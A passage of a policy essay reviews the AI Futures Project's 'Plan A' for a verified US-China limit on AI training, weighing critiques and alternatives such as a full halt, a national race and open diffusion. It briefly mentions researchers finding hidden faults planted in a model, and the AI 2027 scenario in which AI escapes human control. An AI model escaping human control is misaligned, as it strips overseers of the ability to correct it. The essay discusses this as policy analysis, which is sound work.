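| American leaders want a deal | A major presidential candidate proposes a limit on training and explains how inspectors would check it |
| China prefers a tie to a race | China lets foreign inspectors try out monitoring equipment in one of its data centres |
| Inspectors can detect forbidden training | The equipment withstands attacks by independent experts in a working data centre |
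| Governments can find the chips | Both countries require owners to report where their advanced chips are |
| Companies can't block the deal | Congress limits how much computing power they may spend on research |
| Later leaders keep the deal | Limits on AI pass into law with votes from both American parties |
| Cheating has consequences | The two governments agree in writing how each may respond to a violation |
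| Small computers can't train dangerous AI | The computing power needed to match last year's best model falls more slowly |
| Alignment research works | Researchers reliably find hidden faults that another team has planted in a model |
| People accept losing their jobs to AI | A law creates a payment that governments can increase as employment falls |

Kokotajlo wants some of these measures whether or not a deal follows. He suggests, for example, that companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research.

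A Chinese trial of the equipment would be the strongest sign, because Beijing would have to give up some secrecy, which the existing US-China dialogue on accidents doesn't require. A successful attack on the equipment would be equally informative. In the two-firm pausing game, a joint pause fails if cheating goes undetected too often, and the same applies to two governments.

### Would China agree, and would the deal hold?

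The AI Futures Project expects China to agree because China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with America but never a deal that kept it permanently behind. Mowshowitz concludes that, if Yishan is right, there may be no terms both governments could accept.

The same problem exists on the American side. By Davidson's figures, the plan raises China's share of the world's computing power from 8 percent to 20 percent by 2040 and cuts America's from 80 percent to 35 percent. China also gets every published algorithm. These terms would attract Beijing, but an American president would struggle to defend them at home. China also loses its main reason to sign if it catches up before 2029.

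Davidson's main worry is what happens if the deal breaks down. The plan holds back software but keeps adding chips, about 100 times as many by 2033 and 10,000 times as many by 2040. At five times the speed for every tenfold increase, a takeoff would then be

**5² = 25 times as fast in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040**

A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Whoever broke the deal could have superintelligence before anyone had decided how to respond.

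The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but a government might not carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works when both sides hold back, whereas holding back here lets the cheat win. If America cheated in 2040 and China responded as planned, both would lose their main data centres and have only the chips they had stored. China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

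Davidson would start by limiting chips and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to scrap data centres already built. The drawback is that better software can leak to hidden projects. In *Plan A*'s list of suggestions for further work, the AI Futures Project accepts that limiting computing power might be easier to enforce. Davidson's criticism is the most damaging because it relies on the group's own estimates, and his version seems the safer place to start.

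### Government power and the cost of delay

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan gives governments the means to repress people. He argues that its inspections would catch countries that break the deal but do little about governments that abuse their new powers. Ramez Naam calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian" in effect, though not in intention.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that the plan would not create a central planner. Private companies would still develop AI, and the public could see the evidence behind each ban. It adds that a president can already use emergency laws to inspect data centres and take control of companies. This answers only part of the objection. Publishing the evidence would help Americans challenge a bad decision in court or at an election, but Chinese citizens would have far less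 chance to do so. A permanent inspection service is also easier to abuse than an emergency power that a president has to justify each time.

Delay would also postpone cures for diseases and prolong people's exposure to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the plan calls for moving quickly to expert-level AI and pausing only then. Researchers would then be studying systems close to the dangerous ones, which a pause in 2023 would not have allowed.

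The plan would still be a costly mistake if superintelligence is decades away. Mowshowitz, who wants governments to consider Plan A seriously, agrees that they should not adopt it in that case. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to reject the plan but could still support the monitoring research, which is much cheaper.

### A full halt, a national race or open diffusion

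*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that countries would adopt in stages. It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also favours a halt, thinks people working with AI on alignment will probably reach wrong answers and press on anyway. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it would not necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely.

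The AI Futures Project calls a full halt "Plan S" and considers it a serious alternative. It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so and restart the race. A halt would therefore be better if the treaty were stable and expert-level AI would help little with safety.

The case for a national race is that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone, and that racing needs no agreement with a rival. But a lead is useful only if America can protect it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing parts could contain Chinese sabotage tools from the start, and that moving the supply chains home would take years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a government-run project that would keep checking whether it could control what it was building and would remain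 able to turn back. Being able to turn back makes a race safer only if leaders would do so with a rival close behind.

Supporters of open diffusion want AI to spread widely while societies strengthen their defences. Krier favours trial and error, with precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants more secure software and hardware, better protection against pandemics, and secure supplies of food and other basics. He considers these measures worthwhile whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or superintelligence arrives by 2030. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts they would be enough against superintelligence.

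Buterin also suggests a compromise for people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. They would agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of these occurred by a set date. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to occur, and people who fear superintelligence could accept because they expect them to. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would honour the agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs they once called obvious. Some triggers, such as unemployment, could also come too late. In *AI 2027*, AI escapes human control while most people still have jobs.
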